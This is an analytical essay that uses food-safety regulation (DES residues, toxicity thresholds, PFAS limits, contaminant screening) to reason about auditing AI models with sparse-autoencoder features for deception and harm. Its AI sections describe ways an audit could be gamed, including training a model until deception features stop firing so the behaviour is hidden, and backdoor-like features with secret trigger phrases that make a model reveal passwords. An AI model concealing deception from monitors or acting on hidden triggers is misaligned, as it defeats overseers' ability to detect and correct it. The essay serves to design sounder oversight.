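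The industry's fear soon proved justified. Merrill cites an estimate that tests for DES could detect about 100 parts per billion in 1958 and one part per billion or less by 1979. Before 1971, tests found no DES in beef liver if farmers stopped feeding it two days before slaughter. Then new methods found it, and the FDA extended the wait to seven days. When residues persisted, the FDA withdrew its approval for DES in feed. It also withdrew approval for DES implants, because a study using radioactively labelled DES found traces 120 days after implantation. A court overturned these withdrawals in 1974, but the FDA withdrew its approvals again in 1979, with the wording of the proviso unchanged throughout.

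The FDA had meanwhile been looking for a stable definition of an adequate method. At first it asked for the most sensitive method that was practical for government laboratories, so the standard changed whenever chemists improved their instruments. By 1970 it generally required a method that could measure two parts per billion. That was more stable, but it ignored that two parts per billion of one drug could be far more dangerous than the same amount of another. In 1973 the FDA proposed to base the required sensitivity on risk.

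The version it adopted in 1987 starts from $S_o$, the concentration in the whole diet that corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million in test animals. Meat is only part of the diet, so it can contain a higher concentration. Laboratories also measure a single "marker" substance instead of everything the drug turns into. In simplified form, the level that a method must be able to detect is

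$$R_m = \frac{r\,S_o}{f}$$

where $f$ is the share of the diet that comes from the treated animals, and $r$ is the marker's concentration as a fraction of the total residue of concern. If $S_o$ is 1 part per billion, $f$ is a quarter and $r$ is a half, then $R_m$ is 2 parts per billion. The 1987 rule treated anything at or below the corresponding risk level as "no residue", even if a laboratory had detected it.

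The FDA and the EPA asked the Justice Department whether this was legal, and received three answers:

- The FDA may reject a method that cannot detect residues at the one-in-a-million level. The law requires companies to prove that a product is safe, and an insensitive method cannot do so.
- The FDA need not switch to a more sensitive method whenever one becomes available. Nothing in the proviso requires this, and Flemming had told Congress that it would not happen.
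- The FDA may not treat a detected residue as no residue, however small the risk, because that contradicts the plain meaning of the words.

The FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) changed the rule accordingly. In the version in force in August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) defines "no residue" as a marker level below the detection limit of the approved method. That limit must be no higher than $R_m$. Suppose a liver contains 1 part per billion of the marker from the example above:

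| Detection limit of the method | Result under the 1987 rule | Result under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 parts per billion | No residue | Residue found |
| 2 parts per billion | No residue | No residue |
| 5 parts per billion | FDA rejects the method | FDA rejects the method |

The two rules differ only when the approved method is more sensitive than necessary. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in a footnote that the FDA could get much the same results as before by approving a method that just reaches the required level. A drug company has a reason to offer such a method, because a more sensitive one could force farmers to wait longer before slaughter. The FDA recognised that waiting periods might increase but expected the cost to be very small. It received no public comments on the change.

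### Reference points for action in the European Union

European regulators had a similar problem with chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that can cause a fatal blood disorder. They could not establish a safe level, so the European Union banned its use in food-producing animals in 1994. With a limit of zero, a shipment of shrimp could pass in one country and fail in another whose laboratories had more sensitive equipment.

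In 2002 the EU introduced minimum performance levels for its official laboratories. From 2003, each had to be able to detect chloramphenicol at 0.3 parts per billion. This did not make it legal to sell food containing less, and a laboratory with better instruments could still report smaller amounts. In 2005 the EU began using the same levels, called reference points for action, to decide what to do with imports. Authorities had to reject food at or above the level but could let food below it enter the market.

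A 2009 regulation extended this approach and based the reference points on what official laboratories can reliably measure. It also provided for the European Food Safety Authority to assess whether those reference points protect health. The EU later lowered the reference point for chloramphenicol to 0.15 parts per billion, effective November 2022. Better instruments still led to a stricter limit, but it took effect for every laboratory on the same date, which was announced years in advance.

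Authorities still record a finding below the reference point and investigate possible illegal use, and they must report any recurring pattern to the European Commission. The drug remains banned. This avoids the contradiction in the FDA's 1987 rule, because nobody has to claim that a residue is absent when a laboratory has found it.

### A release rule of "no deception features found"

Suppose a regulator allowed companies to release a model only if an SAE audit found no deception features. If the rule covered every feature in the dictionary, almost any capable model would fail, since models learn about deception from ordinary text. A more reasonable rule would require that no feature labeled as deception become active during a fixed set of test conversations. Even this rule would become stricter with each larger dictionary.

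Larger dictionaries include rarer concepts. If some form of deception accounted for one in five million words, the two smaller Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries would probably have no feature for it, but the largest probably would. The same model could then pass an audit that used either of the smaller dictionaries and fail one that used the largest.

Another reason is that more features produce more false alarms. Suppose each live feature independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being active in the test and wrongly labelled as deception. With $n$ live features, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$. For the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this gives:

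| Live features | Concept frequency with roughly even odds of a feature | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 million | 1 in 1 million | 64% |
| 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 93% |
| 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million | over 99.99% |

The false-alarm rate is invented, and real errors would not be independent, but any fixed rate has this effect. An entirely honest model would almost certainly fail an audit with the largest dictionary.

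A company could pass the audit more easily by using worse tools. It could train a small dictionary, use training text that contains little deception, or examine only one layer. It could also choose milder labels, such as "strategy" or "role-play", much as officials could avoid the Delaney Clause by not calling something a carcinogen. A competitor with a more thorough audit would be more likely to fail. Unlike a cow's liver tested for chemicals, a model can also adapt to the test. A company might train its model until the deception features stopped activating, which could hide the behaviour from the audit without removing it.

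The DES rules suggest a partial fix. The regulator would decide how sensitive an audit must be, reject any that fell short, and update the requirement only for a good reason. Since each model needs its own SAE, the regulator would have to approve a procedure rather than a single SAE, and then test how well each company's SAE performed.

Those tests could use transcripts in which researchers know the model is deceiving someone, for example because they trained a copy of it to do so. If an audit flagged all of 299 such transcripts, chosen at random, the regulator could be 95% confident that the audit catches at least 99% of similar cases. An audit with a lower catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$). The regulator would also need honest transcripts, including fiction about liars and discussions of fraud, to measure false alarms.

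A fixed method would prevent the rule from tightening every time someone trained a larger dictionary, and it would exclude the weakest tools. Companies would still have a reason to do no better than the minimum, as drug companies do. They could also train their models to pass a known test, so the regulator would have to keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly. A high score on deception that researchers have created would be weak evidence that the method can detect forms nobody has thought of.

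A larger problem is choosing the required sensitivity. The FDA derives its requirement from an estimate of cancer risk, but nobody can yet say how much activity in a deception feature corresponds to a given chance of harm. Any requirement for audits would be a convention, like the two parts per billion that the FDA used around 1970. A more sensitive audit also would not show whether a model was deceiving someone or recognising a scam.

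For these reasons, the European approach seems better than the American one. An active deception feature would lead someone to read the transcript, and weaker activity would be recorded so that a recurring pattern could prompt an investigation. The decision about release would depend on what the model had done. A company with a more sensitive SAE would have more transcripts to review but would not automatically fail for detecting more.

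## Thresholds for what has never been tested, and whether features could have one

The European reference points apply to drugs that regulators have already banned, but many traces in food come from substances that nobody has tested. Manufacturers use at least 4,000 chemicals to make packaging and other materials that touch food, according to *Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC)* (Geueke, 2013). Regulators eventually set thresholds below which they would not require toxicity tests. A similar threshold could let interpretability researchers set aside most of the features in a dictionary, if they had the data to justify one.

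### Monsanto v. Kennedy

In the 1970s Monsanto and other companies wanted to sell plastic drinks bottles made from acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. The newest bottles contained about 3.3 parts per million of leftover acrylonitrile. Tests that could detect 10 parts per billion in the drink found none, but the FDA banned the bottles. It had data on bottles with more leftover acrylonitrile, and it assumed that the amount entering the drink fell roughly in proportion to the amount left in the plastic. On that assumption, the new bottles would also release some, but too little for the tests to detect.

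In *Monsanto Company v. Donald Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit considered whether this made acrylonitrile a food additive. The FDA could argue that every package adds something to its contents, because by the second law of thermodynamics any two substances in contact will exchange at least a few molecules. The court held that this was not enough, and that the FDA had to show with a fair degree of confidence that a substance migrates in more than insignificant amounts. The FDA could show this with a sound projection from reliable data, without detecting the substance directly.

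The court added that the FDA may, but need not, ignore migration "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns", and must give its reasons if it does.

By the time of the ruling, laboratories could detect 0.1 parts per billion, a hundred times less than when the case began. The new evidence supported the FDA's projection for the bottles it had considered. But Monsanto's expert argued that with even less leftover acrylonitrile, the plastic would hold the remaining molecules so firmly that none would escape. The court sent the case back so that the FDA could consider this argument. Later thresholds raise the same problem, because they also use large, measurable effects to predict tiny ones.

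### How the FDA arrived at 0.5 parts per billion

The ruling did not give the FDA a numerical threshold. A 1967 proposal was to ignore packaging chemicals that made up less than 100 parts per billion of the diet, and in 1969 an FDA official suggested 50 parts per billion. FDA staff wrote in Food Safety Magazine that until the 1980s the agency lacked toxicity datasets large enough to justify a threshold.

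The FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) finally set one. The agency wanted an amount that would pose a negligible risk even if the untested substance later turned out to cause cancer. Its reasoning had four steps:

1. Take 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. For each, find the $TD_{50}$, the daily dose per kilogram of body weight that gives cancer to half the animals, after allowing for tumours that would have occurred anyway.
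2. Assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, and calculate the dose $d$ that carries a lifetime risk of one in a million. A risk of one half is 500,000 times as large, so

$$d = \frac{TD_{50}}{500{,}000}$$

3. Plot the results for all the chemicals. On a logarithmic scale they form a bell curve, so a few carcinogens are extremely potent, a few are very weak and most are in between.
4. Choose an amount at which most of these carcinogens would pose a risk below one in a million.

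The FDA chose a threshold of 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, which is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of food. It assumed a person consumes 1.5 kilograms each of solid food and liquid a day, so the threshold allows 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 micrograms a day. For a 60-kilogram person, that is 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Multiplying by 500,000 gives 12.5 milligrams per kilogram, so a carcinogen with that $TD_{50}$ would pose a risk of one in a million at the threshold, and a more potent one would pose a higher risk.

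Many carcinogens are more potent. Nielsen and Larsen (2011), in *The Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) concept*, give the chance that an untested substance would stay within the one-in-a-million risk at different intakes. The answer depends on how many untested substances cause cancer:

| Daily intake | If all cause cancer | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 micrograms | 86% | 93% | 99% |
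| 1.5 micrograms | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| 6 micrograms | 46% | 73% | 95% |

At the FDA's threshold, a carcinogen has a 37% chance of exceeding the target risk. The excess would usually be modest, since 86% of carcinogens would stay below a risk of one in 100,000. The 96% chance that an untested substance stays within the target depends on the assumption that at most one in ten untested substances is a carcinogen.

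The FDA also looked at harms other than cancer. In two-year feeding studies of 220 chemicals, only five, all pesticides, had toxic effects below 1,000 parts per billion, and none had them below 100.

Several packaging companies and trade associations called the threshold too strict, but the FDA replied that none had supplied data to support a much higher one. The agency also rejected a proposal to test one or two members of a chemical family and exempt the rest. Chemicals with similar structures can vary widely in toxicity, as the 75 chlorinated dioxins do.

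### What the FDA will not exempt

A substance needs more than a low concentration to qualify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* (2013), it must not have caused cancer in people or animals, and its chemical structure must give no reason to suspect that it would. The FDA could hardly exempt known carcinogens, because courts had held that the Delaney Clause has no exception for small risks. The regulation also excludes substances that contain a potent carcinogenic impurity, have a technical effect on the food, or significantly harm the environment.

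Companies have to estimate how much of the substance people will eat. If their tests find none, the FDA uses the test's detection limit in its estimate instead of assuming zero. This discourages companies from choosing an insensitive test, which the DES rules encouraged. The FDA can also reconsider an exemption when new information appears.

Agency staff estimated that the programme had saved 100 to 150 working years. Examining the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take several times that.

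### Thresholds based on chemical structure

The FDA's threshold is the same for every substance that qualifies. The threshold of toxicological concern, a later approach, allows more of a substance whose structure suggests it is relatively harmless. It sorts substances into three classes using 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure, that three toxicologists devised in 1978. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) describes the classes. Class I contains simple molecules that the body breaks down efficiently. Class III contains molecules whose structure gives no strong reason to presume safety, or even suggests toxicity. Class II is in between.

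In 1996 Munro and colleagues used animal studies of 613 chemicals to set a threshold for each class. For every chemical, they took the highest dose without an observed effect, using the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. The threshold $T$ for a class is

$$T = \frac{60\,N_5}{100}$$

where $N_5$ is the fifth percentile of these doses, so about 95% of the chemicals in the class have a higher one. The 60 is a person's weight in kilograms, and the 100 is a safety margin for differences between animals and people and among people. In Class III, $N_5$ is 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day, which gives a threshold of 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms.

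| Group | Threshold in micrograms per person per day |
|---|---|
| Substances that may damage DNA | 0.15 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides | 18 |
| Class III | 90 |
| Class II | 540 |
| Class I | 1,800 |

The value for substances that may damage DNA comes from cancer data instead of this formula. It is a tenth of the FDA's threshold, although the FDA's rule also excludes substances whose structure suggests they may cause cancer.

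Before using the table, an assessor has to know the substance's structure and estimate how much of it people consume. The approach does not cover metals, proteins, steroids, nanomaterials, substances that build up in the body, or several families of very potent carcinogens. If the approach covers the substance and intake is below the threshold, harm is unlikely and further study is a low priority. If intake is higher, assessors need evidence about that particular substance.

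European regulators have used this method to clear a large backlog. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* (Serafimova, Coja and Kass, 2021) reports that by 2010 the European Food Safety Authority had evaluated more than 2,000 of roughly 2,500 flavourings. Another 400 still needed experimental data.

### Potency categories for nitrosamines

The threshold of toxicological concern excludes some chemical families, including nitrosamines. Many nitrosamines are potent carcinogens, so a general threshold could permit a dangerous amount. In 2018, regulators found nitrosamines in valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, and later in other drugs. They then needed limits for individual nitrosamines, many of which nobody had tested for cancer.

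The usual limit for a DNA-damaging impurity in medicine is 1.5 micrograms a day, the same as the FDA's food threshold but based on different reasoning. Nielsen and Larsen explain that European regulators started from the lower value of 0.15 micrograms and accepted ten times the risk, one in 100,000, because patients benefit from the medicine. Even this limit is much too high for the most potent nitrosamines.

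In 2023 American and European regulators adopted five potency categories. Many nitrosamines become dangerous when enzymes in the body attack a carbon atom next to the nitrosamine group. Assessors therefore count the hydrogen atoms on the neighbouring carbons, and check whether other parts of the molecule make the attack easier or harder. The result determines the category and the daily limit:

| Category | Daily limit in nanograms |
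|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 in the United States, 18 in the European Union |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 |
| 4 and 5 | 1,500 |

Regulators could divide up the family because chemists understood the mechanism by which many of its members cause harm and had animal data on enough of them to link structure to potency. Before chemists knew this, it was safer to exclude the whole family.

### Criticisms of these thresholds

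Critics question whether the tested chemicals represent the untested ones. Class II had only 28 chemicals, so one or two of them largely determine its fifth percentile. *Development of a New Threshold of Toxicological Concern Database* notes doubts about whether values derived from the original 613 chemicals apply outside food.

According to Nielsen and Larsen, the spread of cancer potencies stayed much the same when researchers expanded the database from 343 carcinogens to 709. Toxicologists tend to test chemicals that already look suspicious, so the chemicals in the databases are probably more dangerous than the average untested one.

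A more direct check is to apply the thresholds to chemicals whose safe intake is already known. Geueke describes a study of 232 chemicals from packaging and similar materials, in which the general threshold was lower than the tested safe intake for 96%. Another 3% belonged to groups that assessors should have excluded. For the remaining 1%, the threshold was too high, and the researchers could not explain why.

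Batke and colleagues tested a harder case in *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, using carcinogens that do not damage DNA. After removing substances that might build up in the body, they calculated a Class III threshold of 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, close to the original 1.5. These results are good evidence for using the thresholds on ordinary organic chemicals, provided that assessors can tell in advance which substances to exclude.

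Mixtures are a harder problem. If a person consumed a thousand substances that each carried a risk just under one in a million, the combined risk could approach one in a thousand. More and colleagues recommend adding up the doses when the components are known. When some are unknown, assessors can treat them as a single DNA-damaging substance, but only after ruling out the excluded groups. This works for one contaminated product but is much harder for everything a person eats, drinks and breathes, because nobody has a complete list.

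Critics also argue that some substances, especially those that act like hormones, may have effects at low doses that high-dose tests do not predict. Defenders reply, correctly, that ordinary risk assessment has the same problem, but an ordinary assessment would at least include data on the substance in question. Nielsen and Larsen advise against using the approach for hormone-like chemicals, while Geueke reports that the European Food Safety Authority recommended in 2012 using it for all but steroids until wider European work was finished.

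### PFAS in drinking water

All these thresholds depend on the harmless amount being large enough to be useful in practice. It was not for two PFAS: PFOA, used to make non-stick coatings, and PFOS, used in stain repellents and firefighting foam. In June 2022 the EPA issued interim advisory levels for lifetime exposure through drinking water of 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.02 for PFOS. Laboratories could not reliably measure amounts below about 4 parts per trillion, a thousand times the advisory level for PFOA, so a test that found neither chemical could not show that the water met the advisory levels.

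In 2024 the EPA set a health goal of zero for both chemicals and a legal limit of 4 parts per trillion. That limit is about the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can measure reliably. The law firm Goldberg Segalla's *EPA to Issue Two New PFAS Rules Impacting Drinking Water* calls it the lowest detectable level, but some laboratories can detect less. The limit reflects what utilities can measure and achieve, so water that meets it may still carry some risk.

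A person who drinks two litres of water a day at the drinking-water limit for PFOA takes in 8 nanograms of it. The FDA's threshold for untested packaging chemicals is nearly 190 times that amount, and the Class III threshold is more than 11,000 times. Assessors should not apply the Class III threshold to PFOA because it stays in the human body for years, but they can exclude it on those grounds only if someone has already found that out.

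The EPA also set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three other PFAS: PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. It regulated mixtures of these three and a fourth chemical, PFBS, using a hazard index. As the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* explains, the index divides each concentration by the health-based value for that chemical and adds the results:

$$H = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{R_i}$$

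Here $C_i$ is the concentration of chemical $i$ and $R_i$ is its health-based value. The index, $H$, must not exceed 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA would meet both individual limits of 10, but its index would be 1.2. The index deals with part of the mixture problem, for four chemicals that regulators have studied individually.

On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the three limits of 10 parts per trillion and the mixture rule. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that a federal appeals court had already refused several EPA requests to strike down the rules for these chemicals. A separate proposal would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let eligible water systems apply for an extension from 2029 to 2031. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal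 was final on 21 November, so all the 2024 requirements remained in force.

### What a threshold for features would need

With a feature threshold, researchers could set aside an unassessed feature that is active too rarely or weakly to matter, even if it were as harmful as most features they had tested. To establish the threshold, they would need three things that correspond to the toxicologists' data.

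The first is a reference set of features whose effects researchers have measured. They should choose the features at random from the live ones in a dictionary, because choosing those with worrying labels would show only what features with such labels do. They would then steer each feature while the model carried out a fixed set of tasks, and count harmful actions such as deleting files without permission.

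They would also need a measure of potency. One unit of steering could mean holding a feature at the highest activity seen in ordinary text. The potency $k_i$ of feature $i$ would be the increase in the share of tasks with a harmful action, per unit of steering. Finally, exposure $e_i$ would be the share of real tasks in which the feature is active, multiplied by its average strength in those tasks, in the same units. If effects are proportional to strength, the added risk per task is

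$$r_i = k_i\,e_i$$

Researchers would not know $k_i$ for an untested feature, so they would use a high value from the reference set. If $k_{95}$ is the potency that 95% of the tested features do not exceed, and $r^*$ is the largest risk they are willing to ignore, the exposure threshold is

$$e^* = \frac{r^*}{k_{95}}$$

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers test 1,000 random features and find that, for 95% of the features, one unit of steering raises the share of tasks with harmful actions by at most 2 percentage points. They decide to ignore an added risk of one in a million tasks. The exposure threshold is 0.000001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.00005 units.

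They then look at two features that nobody has tested. In a sample of real use, both have an average strength of 0.25 units when active. The first is active in one task in 20,000, so its exposure is 0.25 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0000125 units. That is a quarter of the threshold, so the researchers set that feature aside. The second is active in one task in 500, so its exposure is 0.0005 units, ten times the threshold. They would need to test it before concluding anything about its risk.

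The experiments behind such a threshold look feasible for a large developer. Testing 1,000 features at three strengths on 2,000 tasks each would take six million runs. With 2,000 runs, researchers could measure a harmful share of about 2% to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. Directly confirming that a feature's risk is no higher than one in a million would take about three million runs without a harmful action, so researchers would have to extrapolate, as the toxicologists do.

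### The premises that fail today

No public reference set of this kind seems to exist. Researchers have steered many individual features, but usually chose them because the labels looked interesting or the effects were strong. Nobody knows whether feature potencies form a stable bell curve, as those of carcinogens do. Harm might instead come from a few very potent features that a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss.

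Proportionality already looks doubtful, because some features in Claude Mythos Preview increased forbidden actions under moderate steering but suppressed them under strong steering. If researchers measured such a feature only at high strength, they would record a negative potency and conclude that it was protective. The dispute about hormone-like chemicals is similar, but here the reversal has appeared in the features that a safety threshold would need to cover.

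The risks from separate features could also add up. If they did, a million features that each added just under one harmful action per million tasks would together add almost one per task. To keep the combined risk at one in a million, the threshold for each feature would have to be a million times lower. The features in the example could then be active in only about one task in five billion. A larger dictionary would require an even lower threshold, but split features may share one effect, and counting that effect once for each feature would overstate the risk.

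Exposure is easier to measure, because developers can record how often features are active in real use. But an attacker can raise it on purpose. Suppose a feature responds only to a secret phrase that makes the model reveal passwords. In ordinary use it might be active once in a million tasks, well below the threshold, until an attacker learns the phrase and types it repeatedly. Features that might respond to hidden triggers would have to be excluded, as toxicologists exclude potent carcinogens, but researchers cannot reliably recognise them in advance.

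Chemists can often tell from a chemical's structure that it belongs to a dangerous family. The closest equivalents for a feature are its label and its direction, but neither reliably indicates harm. The "peaceful" direction, for example, had destructive effects. Researchers would also have to measure potency again after any further training, and a threshold would not cover concepts for which the dictionary has no feature.

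The 1967 proposal for packaging shows the risk of choosing a threshold too early. It relied on 220 feeding studies that measured harms other than cancer, and its threshold was 200 times higher than the one the FDA adopted after studying carcinogens. Researchers who set a feature threshold from tests of one harmful behaviour could likewise set it too high for all the others.

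## Deciding which features to examine first

Without a reliable threshold, researchers cannot rule out most of the features in a dictionary, but they can choose which to examine first. This triage requires weaker evidence than ruling features out, because researchers can still examine a low-ranked feature later. However, nobody will get through a list of 11.7 million features, so the ranking method largely determines which ones anyone examines.

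### How chemists rank signals they cannot identify

Most water tests look for particular chemicals, so a laboratory testing for atrazine would probably miss an unexpected solvent in the same bottle. In non-target screening, chemists record everything their instruments pick up and try to identify it afterwards. In September 2026 the EPA announced a study that will use this approach, among others, to look for more than 1,000 potential contaminants in American drinking water. Western Water's *EPA will search drinking water for hidden pollutants* (2026) reports that the results could help the agency decide which contaminants need more research.

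Non-target screening produces a list of signals, each with a mass and the time the molecule took to pass through the equipment. One sample often gives thousands, far more than a laboratory can identify. LCGC International's *Prioritization Strategies in Non-Target Screening of Environmental Samples by Chromatography* (2026) describes seven ways to choose which signals to work on.

The most obvious method is to compare the signals with a database of known or suspected pollutants. This is quick, but it can only find substances already in the database. Chemists also use quality filters to discard signals that appear in blanks, vary between repeat measurements or have badly shaped peaks. Other filters select chemical families such as PFAS, whose many fluorine atoms shift their exact masses away from those of most organic molecules.

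Comparing samples from different places or times can reveal more. If a signal is as strong in the water leaving a treatment plant as in the water entering it, the plant is not removing the substance that causes it. A signal that appears only in the outgoing water may come from a substance that formed during treatment.

In effect-directed analysis, chemists separate a sample into fractions, test each for biological effects, and analyse those that have any. In a statistical version, they compare many whole samples and look for signals that rise and fall with toxicity. Both can lead them to a harmful substance that is in no database.

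Chemists can also estimate risk before they know what a substance is. Some models predict a molecule's concentration and toxicity from the fragments it breaks into. Dividing one prediction by the other gives a risk quotient:

$$Q = \frac{\text{predicted concentration}}{\text{highest concentration predicted to have no effect}}$$

Suppose one unidentified substance has a predicted concentration of 2 micrograms per litre and should be harmless up to 0.5, which gives a quotient of 4. Another has a predicted concentration of 10 and should be harmless up to 100, which gives a quotient of 0.1. A chemist would work on the first substance, although the predicted concentration of the second is five times higher. The remaining strategy is for very complex data. Software finds the regions that vary most between samples before anyone separates those regions into individual signals.

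LCGC International recommends combining the strategies and gives an invented example. A database search flags 300 suspects. Filters for quality and chemistry reduce these to 100, of which a treatment plant removes 20 poorly. Ten of the 20 appear in a toxic fraction, and five of those are chosen for detailed study based on their predicted risk.

The order of these steps affects the result. A new pollutant that isn't in any database would drop out at the first step, before anyone tested its toxicity. Testing the fractions for toxicity first would keep it in, but the laboratory might then test samples that contain nothing of interest.

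### The Contaminant Candidate List

The EPA uses a larger screening process to decide which unregulated contaminants in drinking water might need limits. The law requires it to publish a Contaminant Candidate List every five years. EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 6--Draft* (2026) describes the current round. The final list was due by 17 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA Places Microplastics, PFAS, Pharmaceuticals and DBPs on Draft Sixth Contaminant Candidate* (2026).

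| Stage | Chemicals remaining |
|---|---|
| Chemicals in the EPA's main data sources | 25,305 |
| Highest scorers in a points-based screening | 274 |
| After removing recent decisions, a pending action and obsolete pesticides | 240 |
| After moving some chemicals into groups | 213 |
| Draft list | 75 |

The first cut removed about 99% of the chemicals and took the least work per chemical. Each chemical received points based on existing data about its health effects and occurrence. EPA staff collected further studies only for the 213 left for individual evaluation. They summarised the evidence on a standard sheet for each chemical, and teams of evaluators used these sheets to agree on recommendations. Where possible, they compared the amounts found in water with a concentration at which they expected no harm.

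The evaluators recommended twelve chemicals that the EPA had decided not to regulate. The agency checked whether new evidence made any of them more worrying, and dropped nine.

A scoring system like this probably favours chemicals that people have already studied, since a chemical without data has few ways to earn points. The EPA partly compensates by listing whole groups. The draft includes all unregulated PFAS that fit a structural definition, because more than 4,000 PFAS have been in use and most have little data. It also includes microplastics, which a member of the public nominated. The EPA still lacks a validated method for measuring microplastics in drinking water and does not know which sizes or types are most harmful.

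The list has included many chemicals but led to few decisions about them. PEER's *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, counts 209 chemicals or groups listed since 1998. It counts only two, PFOA and PFOS, that have led to final limits, apparently leaving out the other PFAS limits that the EPA has proposed to withdraw. Of the 122 chemicals that water systems have had to monitor under a separate programme since 1999, 31 have received a final decision, and 30 of those decisions were not to regulate.

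Finding that a chemical needs no limit is a useful result, so PEER's description of the list as a "regulatory road to nowhere" is too harsh if most of the 30 decisions were correct. The slow pace is harder to defend. The law requires the EPA to decide on at least five listed contaminants every five years, and at that minimum rate, the 75 individual chemicals on the draft list would take 75 years.

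A funnel as strict as the EPA's would reduce the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary to about 35,000. At five minutes each, one person could examine them in a year and a half. A full day each is more realistic for features that need steering tests, and at that rate the work would take almost 140 years.

### Similar strategies for features

Interpretability researchers have search methods that resemble most of the chemists' strategies, and these have similar blind spots.

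| Chemists | Interpretability researchers | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check signals against a database of suspects | Write prompts about a suspected danger | Dangers nobody has thought of |
| Discard unreliable signals | Discard features that do not reappear in other SAEs | Real features that are hard to recover |
| Compare water from two places | Compare features on contrasting prompts, or before and after training | Anything common to both sides |
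| Predict toxicity from a molecule's fragments | Look for features close to a known harmful one | Harmful features unlike the known ones |
| Analyse the toxic fraction | Work back from a troubling transcript, using attribution | Harm that has not happened yet |

The prediction row is the weakest match, because chemists have toxicity data to train their models on and nobody has comparable data on features. Closeness to a known feature is therefore only a hint.

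### Searching with prompts

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched their dictionaries with targeted prompts. They ran the model on a prompt about a subject and read the labels of the features most active on a chosen token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks.

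One prompt often brings up features for punctuation, grammar or particular words. The researchers got better results by combining prompts in three steps:

1. Write several prompts that share the subject but differ in other ways. Claude can supply these, for example by writing varied stories about AIs pretending to be good.
2. Write similar prompts without the subject.
3. Keep the features that are active on every prompt in the first set and on none in the second.

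The second set was especially important for pictures, because some features were active on almost any image. After the researchers removed features that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the bridge.

Requiring a feature to be active on every prompt of one kind and none of the other works for a handful of examples, but with thousands it would reject almost every feature. For the unsafe-code feature, the researchers instead trained a simple classifier on a small collection of programs to tell secure ones from vulnerable ones using feature activity. They then looked at which features the classifier relied on.

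### Safe-SAIL

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, turned contrasting prompts into a procedure for finding safety features in bulk. They used a small Qwen model and 10,000 pairs of user requests about pornography, politics, violence and terror. In each pair, a language model had rewritten the request to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they calculated

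$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{n}$$

where $C$ is the number of original requests that activate the feature, $D$ is the number of rewritten requests that do, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose a feature is active on 300 of 1,000 requests about violence and on 20 of the rewritten ones. Its precision is 300 ÷ 320, or 94%, and its recall is 30%. Features that passed a minimum for both went on to labelling.

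The procedure also saves money at two points, the first being the choice of SAE. Labelling every candidate SAE would be too expensive, so Weng and colleagues first counted the features in each that, in more than a quarter of pairs, were active on the original request but not on its rewritten version. In one layer, the SAE with the highest count had 406 such features, and the full procedure later found 1,160 safety features in it. The SAE with the lowest count had three, and the procedure found no safety features in it. The count was less reliable in the middle of the range, where an SAE with 120 such features yielded more safety features than one with 130.

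The second saving is in checking the labels. The usual test asks a language model to predict a feature's activity on every token. Weng and colleagues instead split each request into eight segments and asked only whether the feature was active in each one. The model generated 55% less text, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the full test.

The published collection of 1,758 labelled features has gaps. The model classified onlyfans.com as an adult site with high confidence, although the three features that responded to other adult sites were barely active on it. Either features outside the collection were responsible, or the model only weakly associates the site with explicit content. In another example, the model did not refuse a harmful request in Hindi, which did not activate features that an English one had activated.

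A more basic limit is that the four domains are subjects that users raise. A feature for violent content may help with moderation, but it is little help in judging whether a model deceives its developers. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment and self-replication among the topics still to cover. They describe their evidence as mostly correlational, with steering tests on only a few features.

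### Ranking by contrast in a preference dataset

Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other, and these pairs provide ready-made contrasts. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used pairs that differed in safety to rank the features of a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. Their score for feature $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

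where $h_i^+$ is the feature's total activity on the preferred answers and $h_i^-$ its total on the rejected ones. $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. A large positive or negative score means that the feature distinguishes the two kinds of answer.

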